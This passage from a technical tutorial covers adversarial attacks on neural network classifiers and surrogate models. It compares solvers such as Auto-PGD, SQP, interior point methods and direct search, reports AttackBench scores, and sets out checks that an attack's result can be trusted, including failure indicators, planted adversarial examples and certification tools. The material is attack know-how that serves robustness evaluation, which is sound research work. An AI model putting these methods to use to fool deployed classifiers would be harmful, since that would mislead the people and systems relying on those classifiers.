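Time grows even faster than memory, because factorising a dense n × n matrix takes about n³/3 operations. The photograph has 49 times as many inputs as the CIFAR-10 image, so its Hessian takes about 2,400 times as much memory to store and about 118,000 times as many operations to factorise.

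Many solvers need only the product of the Hessian H with a vector z. Automatic differentiation can compute this product exactly as the gradient of ∇ℓ(x)·z, with z held fixed. This takes a few times as long as an ordinary gradient, and for the photograph the result occupies 0.6 MB. The conjugate gradient method can then solve the Newton equations, Hd = −∇ℓ, from a series of such products. If H is positive definite, the method needs at most as many products as H has distinct eigenvalues, ignoring rounding. For example, it would need at most 11 if H had ten large eigenvalues and all the others were equal.

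L-BFGS needs no second derivatives, but it only approximates curvature along recent steps. Hessian-vector products give accurate curvature in any direction and suit trust-region solvers, which can follow a direction of negative curvature to the edge of the region. These products don't suit a standard interior point solver like Ipopt, which factorises the KKT matrix and counts its positive and negative eigenvalues. On large images, the full Hessian is too big to form, so such a solver has to use its L-BFGS option.

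SQP's subproblems become harder to solve as the number of inequality constraints grows, so an interior point method is usually the better choice when there are thousands of them.

### Starting points and hybrid searches

SQP benefits more than an interior point method from starting near the solution, because it can start on the boundary of the feasible set and reuse the active constraints. This makes SQP attractive for refining the result of another attack, or for attacking the same input again with a slightly larger budget.

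Sometimes a solver finds no useful solution from any available starting point. Bouchet and Vidal (2025), in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, combine gradient-based attack steps with direct search, which uses only objective values. The direct search tries points at a set distance from the current input, in both directions along n perpendicular lines. If one of these points improves the objective, the search moves there and doubles the distance; otherwise, it halves the distance.

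At every iteration, the hybrid also tries points in unexplored places near the current input. For a continuous network and a suitable bounded feasible set, its limit points are provably local optima, which is a stronger guarantee than stationarity. The proof relies entirely on the direct search and gives no rate of convergence.

In one test, 100 variables controlled a mixture of 100 images, and the goal was to match ResNet18's output for one of them. Starting from an equal mixture, steepest ascent, BFGS and repeated attack steps all failed to get near the known optimum. Direct search came close, and the hybrid of direct search and attack steps came closer by several orders of magnitude. The attack steps succeeded about half the time within the hybrid, probably because direct search had moved the input to places where the gradient was informative.

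Direct search suits problems with tens or hundreds of variables. One full round for the 224 × 224 photograph would take 301,056 evaluations.

### What AttackBench measures

The comparison of 102 attack implementations in the first section comes from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024). They tested attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 from ImageNet. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and mostly ran with default settings. The benchmark records the smallest successful perturbation found during the run, even if the attack later discards it. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget, it searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed.

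The score depends on the radius r that an attack finds for each image and the smallest radius r* that any attack finds. Let ε₀ be the largest r* in the test set. The published definition uses areas under robust-accuracy curves, and over the correctly classified images it is equivalent to

score = Σ max(0, ε₀ − r) / Σ (ε₀ − r*)

A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result wherever this affects the score. The formula gives the most weight to easily fooled images. An attack can fail completely on the hardest image without lowering its score, because r* equals ε₀ for that image. An evaluator of a strong defence should therefore also check robust accuracy at the budget of interest.

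The table gives scores averaged over the models for each data set. Targeted Auto-PGD attacks several wrong classes separately and keeps the best result.

| Data and distance | Auto-PGD | Targeted Auto-PGD | Primal-dual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁ | 90.9% | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 92.9% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 97.5% | 97.6% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ₁ | 98% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
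| ImageNet, ℓ₂ | 95.9% | 98.1% | not in the top five |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97% | 99.2% | 98.2% |

These results support Auto-PGD as the default for ℓ∞ and the primal-dual attack as a strong alternative for ℓ₁. ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack that beat SQUAT on defended networks, scored 92.5% for ℓ₁ on ImageNet. Nearly all the leading attacks set the step length independently of the gradient's size, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size.

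Differences between implementations were large on ImageNet too. Under ℓ₂, Auto-PGD scored 95.9% with the AdvLib library's code and 36.2% with the original code. One difference was that AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy.

The published lists of the best and worst attacks include no SQP or interior point solver. The most similar method is the Brendel & Bethge attack, which solves a small constrained problem at each step and must start from a misclassified image. Foolbox's version succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ₂. Because the test did not limit the size of the perturbation, the failures suggest a faulty run rather than a robust model.

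AttackBench's results can't be used to rank the three families. The studies of SQUAT, PWCF and LogBarrier each compare one constrained solver with first-order attacks, on different models and with unequal amounts of computation, so their results can't be combined into a ranking either. A fair test would run all three families on the same inputs and limit running time as well as passes through the model, because pass counts don't include the time a solver spends on subproblems and factorisations.

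### Case 1: an image classifier with an ℓ∞ budget

For example, Auto-PGD with random restarts is the solver to use against a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The network has no structure that makes a global solution practical, but its gradients are exact and the projection only clips each pixel.

Auto-PGD is worth running with both cross-entropy and a margin-based loss, as well as in a targeted version. If the evaluator also wants radii, the primal-dual attack and FAB can supply them. PWCF is useful as an extra check on images that survive, though it lowered robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point when Liang and colleagues added it to Auto-PGD.

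The best choice of solver can depend on the distance. Frank–Wolfe takes little compute for ℓ₁.₅. A perceptual distance has neither a simple projection nor an easy linear problem, so PWCF is the first choice for it.

### Case 2: a KL attack on a regression with 11 covariates

A Bayesian linear regression predicts the quality of a wine from 11 measurements. The attacker wants its predictive distribution to match a normal distribution with mean μ_A and variance σ_A², under an ℓ₂ budget. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is non-convex, which suggests a local solver. But if the noise variance is known, the divergence depends on the input only through the predicted mean m and variance s, and this allows a global search:

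1. Choose a value of m within reach. The permitted inputs with this mean form a ball with one dimension fewer.
2. Find the smallest and largest s in that ball. Both are quadratic problems over a ball, so both have computable global solutions, and every value in between is attainable.
3. For this m, the divergence falls until s reaches σ_A² + (μ_A − m)² and rises afterwards. Choose the attainable s closest to that value.
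4. Repeat for a fine grid of values of m, and keep the best result.

In the running example, m is always 0, s ranges from 1 to 3.25 and the ideal value is 5. The third step therefore chooses 3.25, which gives the global solution at u = 1.5.

If the noise variance is unknown, the divergence has no closed form, but it is still a one-dimensional integral that standard numerical methods can compute to many digits without random sampling. For a given m, the divergence still has a single minimum as the scale of the distribution varies, so the same search works.

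With an ℓ∞ budget or physical limits on the measurements, the feasible set in the first step would no longer be a Euclidean ball. Running SQP from many starting points is then a good choice. The Hessian has only 121 entries (484 bytes), so thousands of runs are practical. An interior point method would also work, and varying its initial barrier weight is another way to look for different optima.

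### Case 3: a smooth surrogate with physical constraints

Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a neural network. Bouchet and Vidal use a network that models bio-diesel production in 40 tanks. Optimising the settings has the same form as an attack that changes them to push the model's output as high as possible.

The problem has 80 variables (a heating time and a power for each tank), and the objective is the average purity of the product. The temperature must stay at or below 65 °C at 11 points in time, concentrations cannot be negative, and the tanks share an energy budget. Together with the limits on the variables, these constraints give 2,801 inequalities.

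Suppose the network uses smooth units such as tanh and its gradients are exact. The feasible set has no simple projection, which leaves SQP and interior point methods. Each term in the objective and the energy constraint involves one tank, so the Hessian of the Lagrangian consists of 40 separate two-by-two blocks and takes little memory. An interior point method with exact second derivatives is the better first choice because there are thousands of inequalities and no good starting point. SQP could then update the solution after a small change in the limits.

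Bouchet and Vidal replaced the constraints with a quadratic penalty instead of testing SQP or interior point methods, and they started every tank with the same settings. Steepest ascent and BFGS then gave all 40 tanks identical settings of about 60 seconds at 5 watts, which uses almost exactly the whole energy budget. Energy costs seven times as much in the most expensive tank as in the cheapest, so the best plan probably shifts heating towards the cheap tanks. A quadratic penalty has zero gradient until the search exceeds the budget, so the search could not account for these price differences before then. SQP and interior point methods use the gradient of the energy constraint throughout the search, which should help them exploit the differences.

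Direct search and the hybrid ended at uneven settings far from the identical ones. The hybrid needed fewer passes through the network than direct search but took more time. A sensible plan for this kind of problem is to run the interior point method from several uneven starting points and use direct search as an independent comparison.

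## Checking that the answer can be trusted

A solver returns an input and usually a status message such as "converged", but neither shows that the attack was strong. An evaluator can learn more from a series of checks. Those that take seconds come first, because the mistakes they catch would make all the later results meaningless.

### Recomputing the output and the constraints

The evaluator should first run the model on the returned input and recalculate every constraint, without relying on the solver's reported values. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applies this rule. The competing tools try to prove that a network has some property, such as giving the same label to every input within a perturbation budget, or to find a counterexample. When a tool reports a counterexample,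 the organisers ignore the output values in its file and run the network on the input themselves. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

The evaluator must run the model with all its preprocessing. If the result will be an image file, the evaluator should also round the pixels to the 256 levels that the file can store. Rounding moves a pixel value by up to half a level, which can undo an attack that only just crossed the decision boundary.

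Whether an attack succeeds depends on the predicted label, and a higher loss doesn't guarantee success. Of the two altered images from Liu and colleagues described in the first section, the one with the higher loss failed to fool the network. The network gave the true class a lower probability in that image (30%) than in the successful one (35%), but the strongest wrong class reached only 20%, compared with 57% in the successful image.

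The returned point may also be worse than one the attack visited earlier. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used Python libraries returned the last point of a run even when an earlier one had fooled the model. When they repeated one published evaluation, this happened on 23% of the images. A short wrapper that stores the best point so far fixes the problem.

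### Measuring the KKT residual

The KKT residual is the amount by which a point fails the KKT conditions. In the running example the attacker minimises J(u) subject to −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 1.5. If λ_L and λ_U are the multipliers of the lower and upper limits, the gradient condition is

J′(u) − λ_L + λ_U = 0

Neither multiplier can be negative, and each must be zero unless its limit is active.

| u | Slope J′ | λ_L | λ_U | Residual | J |
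|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.2485 | 0 | 0.2485 | 0 | 0.054 |
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.807 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.195 |
| 1.4 | −0.326 | 0 | 0 | 0.326 | 0.082 |

At u = 1.5, a multiplier of 0.2485 on the upper limit cancels the slope of −0.2485, so the point passes. The poor optimum at u = −0.5 also passes, with a multiplier of 1.2 on the lower limit. Even u = 0 passes, although it is the worst permitted input. Of the four points, only u = 1.4 fails, although it is a much better attack than u = −0.5 or u = 0.

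A large residual means that a run is unfinished, but a small one shows only that the solver has reached a stationary point. A second-derivative test rules out u = 0 as a local minimum because the curvature there is −4. The point u = −0.5 passes the test because it is a local minimum, so the evaluator needs other starting points or a global test to show that it is not the global minimum.

For an ℓ∞ attack on an image, a related measure is easier to interpret:

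gap = Σ |gᵢ| rᵢ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss for pixel value i, and rᵢ is how far that value can still move in the direction that raises the loss. The gap is zero exactly at a stationary point. Otherwise it estimates, from the slopes alone, how much the attack could still raise the loss. At u = 1.4 in the running example, the corresponding estimate is 0.326 × 0.1 = 0.033, and moving to 1.5 lowers J by 0.029. With a gap of 0.2, a longer run may well succeed if the image's margin loss is −0.1, but a different start or loss is more promising if it is −5.

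The scale of the objective also affects the residual. Liang and colleagues stopped PWCF when its measures of stationarity and constraint violation were both below 0.01. Dividing J by 1,000 would make the slope at the clean input −0.0012, and the search would pass a stationarity test at 0.01 before taking a step. A vanishing gradient has the same effect. It is safer to compare the residual with the size of the gradient earlier in the run, and to confirm that the attack has improved on the clean input. A run that ends at u = −0.5 fails the second check.

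On a ReLU network, a residual computed from a single gradient can stay large at an optimum that lies on a kink. PyGRANSO's stopping test, which averages nearby gradients, is more reliable there.

### More iterations, restarts and solvers

Liang and colleagues tested whether AutoAttack's default iteration limits, such as 100 per run for Auto-PGD, are high enough. They ran Auto-PGD and FAB on 88 CIFAR-10 images for up to 500 iterations and on 85 ImageNet-100 images for up to 1,000, and recorded when each run reached its best value. For many images the best value came after the default limit, and the number of iterations needed varied widely between images. Some runs might have improved further with even higher limits.

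These results probably exaggerate the problem for Auto-PGD. It spreads its step-size reductions over the whole run, so a run of 500 steps reaches its best value later than a run of 100. A higher loss also changes robust accuracy only if it changes the predicted label. Stopping FAB early has a more direct effect, because it leaves a larger radius.

A better test is to run the whole attack again with twice as many steps and count the additional images on which it fools the model. If both runs use the same images, the comparison has no sampling error, since each additional success proves that the earlier figure was too high. The evaluator can keep doubling the number of steps until the count stays at zero.

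Pintor and colleagues give the example of an ensemble defence whose developers measured 48% robust accuracy with 10 steps of PGD. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell to zero.

More steps do not help a search that has settled in a poor optimum. The evaluator should then add random restarts, although these can all fail if good starting points are rare, and pool the results with those of a different solver. The evaluator could also try a second implementation of the same attack, because Cinà and colleagues found differences between libraries.

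### Consistency tests

Some results are impossible if every solver has found the best answer, so an evaluator who sees one knows that a solver has failed.

**A larger budget cannot weaken the attack.** Every input allowed at a budget of 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If the loss falls or an image becomes robust again at the larger budget, the search at that budget missed a point found at the smaller one. This may have happened in the distribution attack on the housing data. Starting the larger-budget search from the smaller-budget result and keeping the best point prevents this.

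**An unlimited budget should break every image.** The feasible set then contains valid images of every class, so adversarial inputs certainly exist.

**An attack without gradients should not beat one that uses them.** In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, PWCF with cross-entropy left the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model with 88.7% robust accuracy, while Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs, left it with 71.6%. The Square Attack result alone would have shown that 88.7% was too high.

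**Radii must follow the order of the norms.** For any change δ, the ℓp length never increases as p grows. For instance, the change (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.7 under ℓ₁, 0.5 under ℓ₂ and 0.4 under ℓ∞. The true radii of an image must therefore satisfy

r₁.₅ ≥ r₂ ≥ r₈

Liang and colleagues checked 60 CIFAR-10 images, and PWCF's radii had the right order on all of them. This is a weak test for images because the norms can differ widely. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, the ℓ₂ length is about 55 times the ℓ∞ length, so a radius can be several times too large without breaking the order. Measuring each perturbation under every norm is more informative. If the perturbation found by the ℓ₁.₅ attack has an ℓ₂ length below the reported ℓ₂ radius, the ℓ₂ search failed to find the smallest perturbation, and the evaluator can report the smaller length instead.

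**The max-loss and min-radius forms must agree.** Liang and colleagues took the radius r that PWCF had found for each image and ran the max-loss attack at 0.8r and 1.2r. If all the radii are correct and the attack works perfectly, robust accuracy should be 100% at 0.8r and 0% at 1.2r.

| Distance | Robust accuracy at 0.8r | Robust accuracy at 1.2r |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁.₅ | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ₈ | 93.33% | 1% |

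The results at 0.8r mean that the reported radius was at least 20% too large for one of the 60 images under ℓ₁.₅ and for four under ℓ₈. At 1.2r, an adversarial input existed for every image, because the min-radius search had already found one at distance r, so the 13% is entirely due to failures of the max-loss attack. An evaluator who had run only the max-loss form would have overstated ℓ₁.₅ robustness by 13 percentage points, although Liang and colleagues describe the solution quality as reasonable. Even perfect scores would not have proved the radii correct, because PWCF solved both forms and could have missed the same adversarial inputs both times.

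### How attacks fail

Attacks commonly fail because of gradient masking. A defence masks gradients, sometimes by accident, when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial inputs. Pintor and colleagues built automatic indicators for six kinds of failure. The table covers these and adds oscillation, line-search failure and feasible but unsuccessful points.

| Failure | What the evaluator sees | Usual remedy |
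|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradient | The gradient is zero or has many zero entries | Use the raw scores, or rescale them |
| Non-differentiable defence | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the component's derivative with a usable approximation |
| Random or very noisy defence | The loss changes sharply between almost identical inputs | Average the loss over many random draws |
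| Successful point discarded | The returned input fails, although an earlier one fooled the model | Store and return the best point |
| Early stop | The best loss is still improving at the end | Run more steps or take larger ones |
| Oscillation | The input keeps moving but the best loss does not improve | Shorten the step or add momentum |
| Line-search failure | The solver stops with a large KKT residual | Check the derivatives and rescale the problem |
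| Attack on the wrong model | The input fools a simplified copy but not the defended model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Feasible but unsuccessful point | The loss is high but the label is still correct | Use the margin loss or target each wrong class |
| Trapped search | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking for unusable gradients and noise on about ten images before the full run, because either fault would waste the whole computation. For noise, they draw 100 points within an ℓ₂ distance of 0.001 of the input and flag the loss as noisy if it differs from its original value by 10% or more on average. After the run, they check whether the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss. If so, the attack stopped too early.

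The gradient test and the early-stop test can both miss problems. The gradient test requires every entry of the gradient to be zero, so it misses a defence like one that Croce and Hein examined, in which almost all entries were zero. The early-stop test misses oscillation, because when a search jumps back and forth across a peak, the best loss stays the same and the run appears to have converged.

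Comparing the directions of successive gradients can reveal oscillation. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded this measure during 20 steps of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had similar robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 (73.0% and 75.3%), but the average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the first step was 0.76 for one and 0.20 for the other. Low similarity is a reason to try a shorter step, but it is weak evidence of how robust the model is.

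Durgule also argues that smooth loss curves cannot measure robustness, because these two networks had similar curves but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. The conclusion may be right, but this comparison doesn't support it, because the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at 0.2. At 0.1 the networks were almost equally robust, so we would expect similar curves.

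A line search fails when no shorter step in the chosen direction gives an acceptable improvement. Bad scaling caused this failure in the min-radius example from Liang and colleagues, who had set the tolerances to 10⁻⁸ to rule out a loose stopping test. A wrong derivative or sampling noise can also cause it. To check a derivative, an evaluator can move a tiny distance forward and backward along the step and compare the change in the objective with the predicted change.

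### What the indicators uncovered

Pintor and colleagues repeated seven evaluations on 100 images each and then fixed the faults their indicators had found. They also ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy and difference of logits ratio losses. The table gives robust accuracy, using the lower of the two Auto-PGD results.

| Defence | Main fault in the evaluation | Original attack | Auto-PGD | After the fixes |
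|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Vanishing gradients | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy loss | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random outputs | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | Tiny gradients, too few steps | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack on the undefended model | 74% | 51% | 1% |
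| Deep neural rejection | Too few steps, trapped search | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Auto-PGD overcame the problems with step size and convergence without any adjustment. It did much worse against noise, randomness and a non-differentiable component, which require a change to the attack itself. Which loss worked better depended on the defense. Against defensive distillation, Auto-PGD left robust accuracy at 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with the other loss. Against the detector, it left 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with the other loss.

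PGD attacks left 0% robust accuracy on an undefended network and 48% on an adversarially trained one, and triggered none of the indicators of attack failure. On six more recent defences, however, Auto-PGD failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on the perturbation size. Pintor and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. The failures prove that the search gets trapped, but they don't show how far the reported accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 is from the true value. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered.

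### Planting an adversarial example

An evaluator can test an attack directly by giving it a model that certainly has an adversarial input. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, construct such a model for each test image:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Sample some points well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge.
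3. Train a new final layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the attack from the original image. Each edge point is a valid adversarial input, so a good attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack used. If these often succeed, the test is too easy.

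Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11 of them. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11, and the researchers broke the other two. The attacks that broke the defences passed the test.

When a defence also rejects suspicious inputs, they run a second version of the test in which the attacker must find an adversarial input that the detector does reject. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the ordinary version but should fail this one.

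The test doesn't require the solver's gradients or multipliers, so it works for SQP and interior point methods as well as PGD. But its model has only two classes, where cross-entropy and the margin loss have the same maximisers, so it can't detect an attack that fails by spreading probability over several wrong classes.

### Exact solvers and certified bounds

All the checks so far can expose a weak attack, but none can prove that no better one exists. For a small ReLU network, a mixed-integer solver can. Rambau and Richter, in *Towards Robust Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a model that minimises the ℓ₁ change and represents each unit by

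w·x + b = a − s, with a ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

where a is the unit's output. A binary variable forces either a or s to be zero. If w·x + b is −0.3, for example, a is 0 and s is 0.3. Once the binary variables are fixed, the problem is linear and easy to solve.

The solver splits the problem by fixing binary variables one at a time, and discards any branch whose lower bound is at least as large as the smallest adversarial change found so far. If it finishes, it returns the exact radius, and if it runs out of time, it returns an interval containing the radius. For example, if the smallest adversarial change found has size 5.0 and the lower bound is 4.2, the true radius lies between them, so the attack overstates it by at most 0.8.

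The proof covers only the problem as written. The model in Rambau and Richter's paper targets one wrong class and can require that class's output to exceed every other output by a set percentage. To find an ordinary robustness radius, the evaluator should set that percentage to zero, solve the problem for every wrong class and keep the smallest result.

The work can double with every unit that might be on or off, so 30 such units allow about a billion combinations. Simple bounds reduce the number of undecided units. If the absolute weights of a first-layer unit add up to 5 and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.02, the unit's input can change by at most 0.1. A unit whose input is 0.3 on the clean image therefore stays on throughout the feasible set and needs no binary variable. Smaller budgets leave fewer units undecided, which makes the proof easier. Still, Rambau and Richter describe the computation as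 considerable for small networks, and in the first section CPLEX ran out of time on a network with just 200 hidden units.

Certification tools avoid much of this work because they don't have to find the exact radius. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds on every layer. If the final bound is too loose to prove that the label stays the same, the tool splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

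| Network | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 |

The competition allowed 116 seconds for each aircraft problem, some of which originally took days, and 100 seconds per image for the two groups of ResNets. A network may appear in the table even if the tools can't certify it at a useful perturbation budget. The VGG-16 problems ranged from changing a single pixel value to changing all of them. The transformers had only two or three layers and a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with a certified bound, which tends to make them easier to certify. VNN-COMP scheduled its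 next competition for July 2026, so newer tools may go further.

Attacks and certification together divide the test images into three groups. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, attacks fool the model on 550, a tool certifies 380 and 70 remain undecided. Robust accuracy is then between 38% and 45%, and only the 70 undecided images need more work. The transformer benchmark consists mainly of undecided images, because it excludes every image on which PGD could fool the model with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps and every image that a simple bound could certify.

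Certification software can contain mistakes too. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* notes, one counterexample within the certified radius is enough to refute a certificate, so certified images are worth attacking as well. Every problem in SoundnessBench, one of the 2025 benchmarks, has a planted counterexample, and some of these counterexamples are deliberately hard for PGD to find. A tool that reports any of these problems as verified almost certainly has a bug. Evaluators can also use the problems to test an attack.
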